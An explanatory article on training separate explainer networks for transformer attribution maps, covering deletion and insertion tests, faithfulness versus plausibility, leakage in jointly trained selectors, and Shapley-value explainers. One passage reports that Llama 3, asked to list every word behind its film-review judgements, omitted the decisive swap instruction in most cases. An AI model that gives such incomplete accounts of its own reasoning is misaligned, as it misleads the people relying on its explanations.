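# Explaining Transformer Predictions with Separately Trained Explainer Models

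## Transformers, attribution maps and how maps are tested

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into small units and repeatedly mixes information between them. Transformers classify photographs, medical scans and texts. Their predictions depend on millions or billions of trained parameters, far too many for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by inspecting them. Since 2017, researchers have tried to explain these predictions by training a second neural network to do so. It receives the same image or text as the first network and scores each part, with higher scores for parts that contributed more to the prediction.

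The *target model* is the transformer whose prediction needs explaining. The *explainer* is a second network, and the set of scores it outputs for one prediction is an *attribution map*. A radiologist could use such a map to check whether a cancer classifier responded to the lesion or to something irrelevant at the edge of the scan. How much maps help people with such checks is disputed, as is whether an explainer built for one task or model is useful for another. Both disputes depend on what a transformer computes and what counts as a good map.

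### From patches to a class probability

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer, which applies a design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches and handles each patch the way a language model handles a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, has 14 patches along each side and 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A trained linear projection turns these numbers into a vector, and the model adds a trained vector for the patch's position, since the pixel values do not indicate the patch's location in the image. The model also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This vector does not correspond to any part of the image and is used to gather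 the information needed for classification. A token is a unit of a transformer's input, so the model processes 197 tokens for an image of this size.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size of the model. Each layer mixes the tokens by attention, a calculation that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write as

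A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV.

The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Each is a vector of length d, and the matrices Q, K and V collect these vectors for all tokens. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a raw score for the pair. The softmax converts a token's raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the weight from an ear patch to a whisker patch is 0.3, the ear patch's update includes 0.3 times the whisker patch's value vector. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own trained projections. A small network then transforms each token separately, and skip connections add the input of each step to its output.

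After the last layer, a linear layer called the classification head uses only the class token to compute one score per class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "cat". Everything before the head is called the backbone. A text transformer works the same way, but its tokens are words or pieces of words instead of patches.

### Attribution maps without a trained explainer

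Attention weights are a convenient basis for explanations because the class token has one weight for every patch and the model already computes them. Some researchers display the last layer's weights directly; others use attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together after adding a term for the skip connections. Both methods ignore most of the network, including the values, the per-token networks and the classification head, so rollout gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat" when a photograph contains both. Chefer and colleagues call the reduction to attention scores "myopic". In language research, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is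 not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative weights did badly in a simple diagnostic test. Their defence applies only loosely to vision transformers because they worked with recurrent networks, an older design. Attention maps still have supporters in vision research, and *There is More to Attention* (2025) proposes filtering the maps statistically to make them both faithful and convincing to people. Unfiltered rollout did poorly in a benchmark by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. On a Base-size vision transformer, its highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point.

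Gradients take the whole network into account. The gradient of a class score with respect to the input measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score, and one backward pass computes it for all pixels. The resulting maps are noisy because a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical, as *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed. *SmoothGrad* reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of the image. The paper also describes saturation, in which a feature matters a great deal overall but has almost no gradient because the score has already levelled off. Transformers add another problem, according to *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024). Attention, normalization layers and some activation functions multiply or divide one function of the input by another, and gradient-based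 contributions then no longer add up to the model's output. *LibraGrad* treats some of these factors as constants in the backward pass. On a test that hides the highest-scored parts of ImageNet photographs first, this raised one gradient method's result from 44.2 to 63.1, where higher is better and a random order gets 26.5. This repairs part of the weakness, but *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) still lists grid-like artefacts and instability among the problems of gradient and attention maps for vision transformers.

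The most direct approach is masking, which hides part of the input, runs the model again and records how the prediction changes. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the copies that left it visible. It needs no access to the model's internals, but Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over every possible set of other regions, require even more computation. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that a standard sampling method needed over 100,000 masked inputs to converge for a vision transformer. Nishankar and colleagues timed most gradient methods at 21 to 40 milliseconds per map, RISE at 0.67 seconds, and sliding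 a grey square across the image at 11 seconds, which comes to about three hours for a thousand images.

A trained explainer moves this computation to an earlier stage. Covert and colleagues, for instance, trained a second vision transformer on the target model's responses to masked images. This explainer then scored all 196 patches of a new image in a single forward pass. The approach is usually called amortized explanation because the computation used in training is spread over every map the explainer later produces. However, the map is itself a prediction and can be wrong. It may also show leakage, meaning that the choice of highlighted regions encodes the predicted class.

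The explainer's map has to be tested against the target model. Comparing it with a map from an older method is a weak test, because the older methods disagree with each other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to the methods' implicit assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions.

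### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion, the two scores that most later work reports. Deletion hides the regions of the image one at a time, starting with the one scored highest in the map, and records the class probability after each step. If the highest-scored regions are the ones the model relies on, the probability drops sharply early on, so a low average is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a high average is good.

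Suppose an image has three patches. A shows a cat's ear, B a whisker and C some grass. The target model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 with no patches visible, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.1 with only C. The probability is 0.9 with A and B visible, 0.5 with A and C, 0.3 with B and C, and 0.9 with all three. One map ranks the patches A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A.

| Test and order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Average |
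|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A then B then C | B and C visible: 0.3 | C visible: 0.1 | nothing visible: 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Insertion, A then B then C | A visible: 0.5 | A and B visible: 0.9 | all visible: 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Deletion, C then B then A | A and B visible: 0.9 | A visible: 0.5 | nothing visible: 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, C then B then A | C visible: 0.1 | B and C visible: 0.3 | all visible: 0.9 | 0.43 |

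The map that ranks the ear first does better on both measures. The averages here are taken over the steps, as in the definition of the insertion score by Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Petsiuk and colleagues compute an area under the curve that also includes the starting point, which changes the scores with three patches but hardly at all with 196.

The deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the patches, so a map with the values 10, 9 and 0 does exactly as well as one with 10, 1 and 0. Small mistakes in the order also change the scores only slightly. The ranking B, A, C gets 0.23 for deletion and 0.70 for insertion, not far from the best. The ear adds 0.4 to the probability when it appears alone and 0.6 when the whisker is already visible, but the map can give each patch only one number.

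Real differences between methods are usually smaller than in this example. When Petsiuk and colleagues tested maps for ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Grad-CAM, a method that combines gradients with the network's internal features, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

With gaps of that size, the method used to hide a region matters. A classifier trained only on complete photographs may respond to the hole itself. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region uncovered on a blank canvas, which the network may well classify as a balloon. They therefore restored regions onto a blurred image in the insertion test. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

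Vision transformers allow a cleaner solution, attention masking, which hides a patch without painting over the image. It sets the patch's raw attention scores to a large negative number before the softmax, so the patch's weight becomes zero and the other tokens interact as if it were absent. The model may still behave oddly if it wasn't trained on images with missing patches. Covert and colleagues dealt with this by training a *surrogate*, a copy of the target model that learns to give sensible predictions on masked inputs.

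In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the masking method affects deletion scores. They computed the scores for several kinds of map, hiding patches in four different ways, on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. With black patches, a random order scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, practically no difference. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. HiResCAM went from slightly worse than random to clearly better. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans and the two leading methods stayed close together throughout, so the experiment gives little ground for preferring either. It gives stronger evidence that deletion scores from different papers are comparable only when the masking was the same.

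### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most people judge an attribution map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and which deletion and insertion are meant to test. If a second, badly trained cat classifier relied only on the grass, a map that ranked the grass highest would be faithful but implausible, while one that ranked the ear highest would be plausible but unfaithful. Petsiuk and colleagues made the same point about classifiers that detect cows by the grass around them, where scoring maps against boxes drawn by people would penalize the map that exposes the shortcut.

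Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation, as when a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending, and a plausible but unfaithful map may then be worse than no map.

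Conversely, a high faithfulness score does not establish that a map helps anyone. Poolpol and colleagues note that a faithful map can be clinically uninformative if the model relies on a confounder, something that merely tends to accompany the disease. That seems right for a clinician who wants to find the lesion, but such a map might be the most useful kind for the classifier's developer, because it could reveal that the model relies on the confounder.

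Deletion and insertion measure faithfulness only indirectly, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the map with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines a particular gap in the insertion test. A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to bring the class probability back, but not whether the model used the same internal computation as on the full image. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than whether it is faithful at all.

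### What it means for an explainer to transfer

"Transfer" can mean three different things. The weakest form is transfer to new images, with the target model and its classes unchanged. Amortized explanation depends on this form, because an explainer that worked only on its training images would save no time.

Transferring an explainer to a new task on the same backbone is harder. Researchers routinely adapt vision transformers to new tasks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, replace the classification head with one that has an output for each new class, then continue training on the new data. A backbone first trained on ImageNet's thousand classes can then be used to classify breeds of cats and dogs. An explainer that learned to produce one map for each ImageNet class has no map for a breed outside that list, even though the backbone's features may have changed very little. Unless the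 backbone was frozen, the further training also changes its weights, so the old and new target models no longer compute the same features, even though they share an origin and an architecture.

The hardest case is transfer to a different model, whose layers may represent the same photograph in a wholly different way. Evidence from methods without a trained explainer gives some reason for caution. Nishankar and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they located objects on eight networks, convolutional and transformer. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Grad-CAM ranked first on several of the networks and last on one. Those methods at least compute new gradients or new masked predictions for every model, whereas a trained explainer relies on what it learned about one model. Training a new explainer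 for each model and finding that they all work shows that the training procedure is general, but it doesn't show whether any one of those explainers would work on a model it was not trained for.

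## 2017–2021: The first trained explainers and how they can leak the answer

The first trained explainers predate the vision transformer by a few years. Researchers tried them on convolutional networks, small text classifiers and synthetic data. Later explainers for transformers reused much of their design and, with it, inherited the risk of leakage. An explainer receives the whole input, so it can predict the class by itself. If it is trained only to select regions from which a second network can predict the class, it may learn to encode the class in its choice of regions.

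### A trained mask for image classifiers

Some earlier methods optimized a separate mask for each image, adjusting it until hiding the masked region lowered the class probability. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, objected that this normally takes more than 100 steps and that the mask overfits to that image. They instead trained a network to produce the mask in one forward pass.

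They wanted the mask to cover a region that is sufficient, meaning that the classifier still recognizes the class when it receives nothing else, and whose removal also destroys the prediction. These requirements can pull apart. In a photograph of several seals, part of one whiskered face was enough for a confidence above 90%, but removing the evidence for "seal" meant hiding a much larger area. The loss for a mask M, an image X and a class c combines both requirements with two penalties:

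L(M) = λ₁ TV(M) + λ₂ AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every position, f_c is the target model's probability for the class, and Φ replaces everything outside the mask. TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which penalizes ragged masks. AV is the average mask value and penalizes large masks. The third term is small when the model gives the class a high probability from the kept region, and the fourth is small when the model gives it a low probability from the rest. For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal set the four constants to 10, 0.001, 5 and 0.3. The exponent of 0.3 keeps the fourth term's penalty substantial at low probabilities, since a probability of 0.01 still counts as 0.25 before weighting.

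Φ caused most of the practical difficulty, because whatever fills the hidden area can itself affect the classifier's prediction. A mask can also contain a fine pattern, almost invisible to people, that overturns the prediction without covering the object. Dabkowski and Gal show such an adversarial mask for a tabby cat. To make these patterns harder to learn, they filled the hidden area with a strongly blurred copy of the image half of the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise. Their network also masked the dominant object at first, regardless of which class was requested. In 30% of training cases, they therefore requested a false class and applied only the area penalty, so that an empty mask was the best answer.

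The trained network processed more than 100 images per second. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate network for each of three ImageNet classifiers. To test them, they drew a box around each map and compared it with boxes drawn by people. The box was wrong for 36.7% of images with ResNet-50, 36.9% with GoogLeNet and 39.8% with AlexNet. For GoogLeNet, the error was 41.7% with gradient maps and 43.1% with individually optimized masks, but it was only 46.3% with a fixed box in the centre of every image. Maps can therefore score well on this test by finding large central objects, and the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

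Another of their tests comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it runs the classifier again. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the map, then computes the logarithm of the crop's relative area minus the logarithm of the class probability. A lower score is better. The trained masks scored 0.318, gradient maps 0.451 and the human boxes 0.284. These scores are good evidence that the masks located regions GoogLeNet could use, but weaker evidence that it had used only those regions on the full image.

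### Maps that are not tied to one classifier

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, saw dependence on a single classifier as the underlying problem. They imagined a dataset in which every image contains the same picture twice, side by side. One classifier may use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy, so a mask trained on either classifier would cover only half of the useful evidence. They wanted a map of all the evidence that any good classifier could use.

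This method trains a mask network and a classifier in alternating steps. The classifier learns to recognize both complete images and images with the masked region removed, so it learns to use any evidence the mask missed. The mask network then learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, with a penalty on the size of the mask. Half of the mask network's steps use the current classifier, and the other half use a stored earlier version. Because the two networks have opposite objectives, revealing the class through the shape of the mask does not help the mask network meet its objective.

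This design had a localization error of 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same architecture trained on a fixed classifier. The gap overstates the benefit of not fixing the classifier, because the fixed-classifier version lacked Dabkowski and Gal's smoothness penalty and random fillings. Their own explainers, also trained on fixed classifiers, had already reached 36.7%. Storing earlier classifiers made little difference, since keeping only the latest one gave an error of 36.5%.

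In a more informative test, Żołna and colleagues applied both kinds of mask to images and ran 37 other convolutional networks on them. Removing the region found by the fixed-classifier version caused errors in most of the networks, but their accuracy rose sharply once a simple inpainting algorithm filled the holes from the surrounding pixels. Evidently, much of the object had survived and the pattern of the mask had caused the errors. Inpainting did not raise accuracy when the mask came from the classifier-agnostic version.

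The explainer also worked on new classes. After training on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it had an error of 40.0% over all classes, compared with 36.9% after training on all of them. On the four groups of unseen classes, the error ranged from 39.5% to 43.1%. This is an early success for transfer to new classes and other classifiers, but the explainer receives only the image, so it gives the same map whatever the target model predicts. If a classifier recognized cats by the grass around them, the explainer would probably still highlight the cat. Its maps transfer because they describe the evidence in the image rather than explain a particular model's prediction.

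### Selecting features for a second predictor

Another line of work replaced the smooth mask with a choice of features. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, in which the user fixes a number k and the explainer, called the selector, picks the k words or patches most informative about the target model's output. Specifically, the selector should maximize the mutual information between the selected features and the output, which measures how much knowing these features reduces uncertainty about the output.

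Computing this quantity directly would require the target model's output distribution given only the selected features, for every possible selection. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the predictor g, to approximate it. The predictor receives the input with all other features set to zero, and both networks learn together to maximize

E [ Σ_y P(y | x) log g(y | x_S) ],

where P(y | x) is the target model's probability for class y on the full input and x_S is the selected part. The expression is highest when the predictor's probabilities match those of the target model. In effect, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, L2X trains a surrogate for the target model alongside the selector.

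Picking k features is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so during training L2X replaces it with a nearly binary mask that gradients can flow through. To build the mask, L2X adds random noise to the selector's weight for each feature and passes the noisy weights through a sharp softmax, which gives one feature a value near 1 and the others values near 0. It does this k times and takes each feature's largest value across the k results. After training, L2X drops the noise and keeps the k features with the largest weights.

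L2X picked ten words from each movie review to explain a convolutional text classifier's prediction. The reviews averaged 231 words. When Chen and colleagues gave the classifier only the ten words, it repeated its original prediction for over 90% of the reviews. People who read only those words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole text. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, an image classifier given only the four patches L2X picked out of 49 repeated its prediction 95.8% of the time.

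A fixed k is awkward because some predictions depend on one word and others on many. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains a selector and a predictor together, as L2X does, but lets the number of selected features vary. The selector assigns each feature its own selection probability and is penalized for every feature it selects. A third network, which predicts the class from the full input, serves as a baseline that makes the training signal less noisy.

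### How the selected position gives away the class

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this arrangement lets the selector make the classification itself and encode it in the features it selects.

Suppose a target model distinguishes cats from dogs. The selector identifies the animal from the whole photograph, then keeps the top-left patch for a cat or the bottom-right patch for a dog. Both patches show only a bare wall. The predictor receives an image that is blank except for the kept patch, and it learns to predict the class from the patch's position. It is then right every time without using the patch's contents.

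Joint training favors this solution over one that selects real evidence for the class. Suppose the training score is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, minus 0.05 for each selected patch. If the selector keeps four patches that show the animal's face, and the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 from them, the score is about −0.05 − 0.20 = −0.25. With the coded selection, the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and only one patch is penalized, so the score is −0.05.

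| Selection | Score if the predictor learns with the selector | Score if the predictor learns from random masks |
|---|---|---|
| One corner patch, its position set by the class | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | −0.69 − 0.05 = −0.74 |
| Four patches showing the face | −0.05 − 0.20 = −0.25 | −0.05 − 0.20 = −0.25 |

The last column shows the effect of a fix from Jethani and colleagues, who trained the predictor on inputs in which each feature stays visible with a probability of 0.5, whatever the class. A visible top-left patch is then equally common for cats and dogs, so the predictor has to rely on what the patch shows. A bare wall gives each class a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, so the honest selection now scores higher. Their EVAL-X method uses such a predictor to evaluate the selections of an already trained explainer. Their REAL-X method uses one to train a new selector, but the predictor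 is never trained on that selector's choices.

The explainer can encode the class by selecting very few features. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature per input. A vision transformer's 196 patches are too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own patch, but they form 19,110 different pairs, so selecting two patches would be enough to identify the class. Different selections can also represent different levels of uncertainty, which lets the predictor reproduce a probability such as 0.7.

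They tested the methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also added BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X, to separate the effect of the repair from that of other technical choices. A classifier using the full images was 97.8% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
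| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached its 96.0% in an extreme setting, with a single pixel per image. With ten digits to choose from, 11.4% is barely better than guessing. Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest number of pixels that kept the method's own predictor nearly as accurate as the full classifier, a rule that favours settings that leak the answer through few pixels. Chen and colleagues had also tested L2X by returning the selected features to the original classifier, which had no chance to learn a code. Their 95.8% for 3s and 8s is hard to attribute to leakage alone, although that classifier had not learned to handle mostly blank images. The MNIST result shows that joint training can leak the answer almost completely, but not that every L2X map is worthless.

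EVAL-X also has a weakness in this test. Its training leaves each of the 784 pixels visible with probability one half, so nearly every training mask shows between 350 and 434 pixels. A mask with one visible pixel is far outside this range, and EVAL-X's output for such a mask is partly extrapolation. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one background pixel cannot identify a digit. For less obvious cases, the evaluator should train on masks of all sizes.

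The results on chest X-rays were similar. The task was to recognize an enlarged heart, which about half of the images showed. L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists were judging plausibility, but their ranking is useful here because the coded selections often left out the outline of the heart, which a doctor needs for the diagnosis.

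Joint training can also produce explanations that omit features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in a model that predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin is abnormal, the heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to show, without showing the value itself. The predictor then infers the troponin result from the type of image it receives, and the explanation omits the blood test. In synthetic data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature in every case, L2X in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. However, REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 10.7% of all selected features compared with at most 3.1%.

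### Defining and detecting leakage

These examples share a structure that Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned into a definition. Let v be the set of selected features and a their values. The explanation encodes the label if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | x_v = a, the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

In the cat-and-dog example, the wall patch alone leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.5. Learning that the selector chose this patch raises it to 1. The definition also covers the hidden troponin test, because the choice of the heart scan reveals something about the patient that the scan does not show. If the two sides are equal, the reader of the explanation has the same information as the predictor.

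Puli and colleagues then found that EVAL-X does not catch every case of encoding. The best possible score under EVAL-X always belongs to an explanation without encoding, but below that score, an encoding explanation can beat a non-encoding one. This matters when someone limits the size of the explanation. They built images from four patches, two of them coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour of the top-left patch determined which of the two animals set the label. Showing that colour and the animal that set the label scored −0.34 under EVAL-X, where higher is better. Showing only that animal scored −0.41, even though this hid the colour used to choose it. Always showing the bottom-right animal involved no encoding but scored worse, at −0.61.

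When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it produced the concealing explanation for every image. The 2021 method therefore prevents the selector and predictor from sharing a private code, but it does not guarantee that the selection shows what determined it. The limit is partly responsible for this result, since no single patch could have shown both the colour and the animal.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty estimates how much the selection itself reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal. With a penalty weight of 20, the concealing explanation dropped to −0.87, below the honest one at −0.61. A positional code like the one with the corner patches dropped from −0.69 to −5.95. In theory, a large enough weight always ranks honest explanations first, but other trained networks have to estimate the penalty, and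 with a large weight their errors can give an honest explanation a low score.

Encoding also occurs without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list all the words behind its judgement. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped.

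EVAL-X can also be gamed deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that uses only the model's predictions and selects words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label. On a dataset of film reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, above the paper's cutoff for suspected encoding. A good EVAL-X score is therefore some evidence against a purely positional code, but it doesn't prove that the target model relied on the selected words.

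Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training can leak when there are few classes, or when each branch of a decision has a separate set of relevant features. The most recent analysis, *Hide&Seek* (2026), drops both restrictions. It shows that L2X and INVASE can still leak when a feature divides the inputs into groups in which the output depends on different features, even if there are many classes or some features matter in several groups.

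Another kind of leakage arises when the user asks for a map of one class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a model that estimates a 55% chance that a patient will return to hospital. The discharge note says that the patient "denies chest pain". A map for the class "will return" can give "chest pain" a high score and "denies" a low one. Someone who reads only the highlighted words may put the chance at 80%, because the map has left out the evidence against the class.

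They found signs of this in heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. When common methods explained the true class, a surrogate often predicted that class better from the highest-scored features than from the complete input. Explaining the predicted class removes this advantage on average, but can still make individual predictions look too certain. *Don't be fooled* proposes instead scoring features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes together. This change raised the score of FastSHAP, an explainer that predicts Shapley values, from −1.851 to −1.400 on retinal photographs, but lowered it slightly on discharge notes, from −0.627 to −0.634. The evidence for the alternative is mixed, but the warning against reading a single-class map in isolation does not depend on it.

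### What freezing the target model prevents

Most later explainers leave the target model unchanged, but this rules out a private code only if every network that receives the explainer's selections is also independent of the explainer. L2X already worked with a fixed classifier, as *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) notes, but still trained a new predictor on the selected features. Any later design that does the same, or that continues to train a surrogate on the explainer's own masks, is just as open to a private code.

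Explainers trained directly against a frozen model, such as Dabkowski and Gal's mask network, DiffMask for text models and LTX for image models, are safer because the frozen model cannot learn that a top-left patch stands for "cat". But if the model already responds to some odd, incomplete image with "cat", the explainer may learn to exploit that response, as happened with the adversarial masks of 2017. Hiding whole patches reduces this risk compared with using a separate mask value for every pixel, and a surrogate trained beforehand on random masks reduces it further.

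FastSHAP and the vision transformer explainer by Covert, Kim and Lee use such a surrogate. They also train the explainer to estimate Shapley values, so it is not rewarded for making a selection that lets another network guess the class. A positional code would only make these estimates worse. Each map still explains only one class and can make that class look too certain.

Freezing does not prevent concealed switches, which occurred in REAL-X even though its predictor was also independent of the selector. Explainers that show only a few regions, like the one-patch version of REAL-X, are the most prone to this fault. A map that scores every patch at least includes the patch whose colour decided which animal counted, and Shapley values can credit that patch because adding it to the others changes the prediction.

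## 2021–2023: Explainers that predict Shapley values

When an explainer predicts Shapley values, each score has a correct value that depends only on how a fixed model responds to masked inputs. Researchers can therefore ask how far a map is from the correct one, which they could not do for L2X or INVASE. However, calculating the correct maps for training would take far too much compute.

### The Shapley value

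The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's profit among its members. For an image, the members are the patches and the profit is the class probability. Let v(S) be the probability when only the patches in the set S are visible, and let d be the number of patches. The Shapley value of patch i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

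where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain patch i, and |S| is the number of patches in S. The second bracket is the gain in probability from adding the patch to S. The first is a weight, chosen so that each set size counts equally in total.

The earlier example had three patches: a cat's ear (A), a whisker (B) and some grass (C). The calculation for the ear has four terms.

| Patches already visible | Probability before | Probability with the ear | Gain | Weight |
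|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The ear's weighted gains add up to 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the whisker and 0 for the grass, which never changes the probability. The three values sum to 0.8, the difference between the probability with all patches visible (0.9) and with none (0.1). Shapley values always sum to this difference, and two patches that contribute equally to every set always receive equal values. These properties are the main reason Shapley values are popular. The ear's 0.5 is still an average of gains of 0.4 and 0.6, which differ depending on which other patches are visible.

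Three patches form 8 sets, but 196 patches form 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹. A computer that ran a billion predictions per second would need about 10⁵⁰ seconds for one image, so people estimate Shapley values by sampling. The best-known method, KernelSHAP, runs the model on randomly chosen sets and fits one score per patch, so that the scores of the visible patches add up as closely as possible to the change in probability. It repeats this process from scratch for each image.

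### Training without correct answers

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) turned KernelSHAP's fitting problem into a training loss. Each training step draws an image, a class and a random set of regions to leave visible. The explainer outputs a score for every region, and the loss is the squared difference between the actual change in the class's probability and the sum of the visible regions' scores. The training data contain no Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer with the lowest possible loss outputs the exact values, provided its scores have the correct sum.

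On tables of census, news and bankruptcy data, where good reference values are practical to compute, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match the accuracy of one pass of FastSHAP. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500. For images, Jethani and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed the highest-scored regions first and measured how often a separately trained evaluation model still gave the original prediction. FastSHAP averaged 0.51, not clearly better than Grad-CAM at 0.52, and KernelSHAP averaged 0.61 (lower is better). When they instead added the highest-scored regions first, KernelSHAP did best at 0.82, followed by FastSHAP at 0.79 and Grad-CAM at 0.74 (higher is better).

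The explainer and KernelSHAP estimated the same quantity from the same surrogate. KernelSHAP ran with its software's default settings, and its maps were visibly noisy. An explainer trained on thousands of images can average out some of that noise. The explainer took 146 minutes to train and then 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 images, while KernelSHAP took almost ten hours to explain them.

### Hiding patches from a vision transformer

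Covert and colleagues adapted this approach to vision transformers and called the result ViT Shapley. The method depends entirely on v(S), so they first examined how missing patches affect a vision transformer's predictions.

Attention masking works only if every layer uses it, because otherwise information from a hidden patch could reach the class token through a visible one. Covert and colleagues compared attention masking with setting the pixels or the patch vectors to zero, inserting random patches from other images, and masking the attention weights after the softmax, which leaves weights that no longer add up to one.

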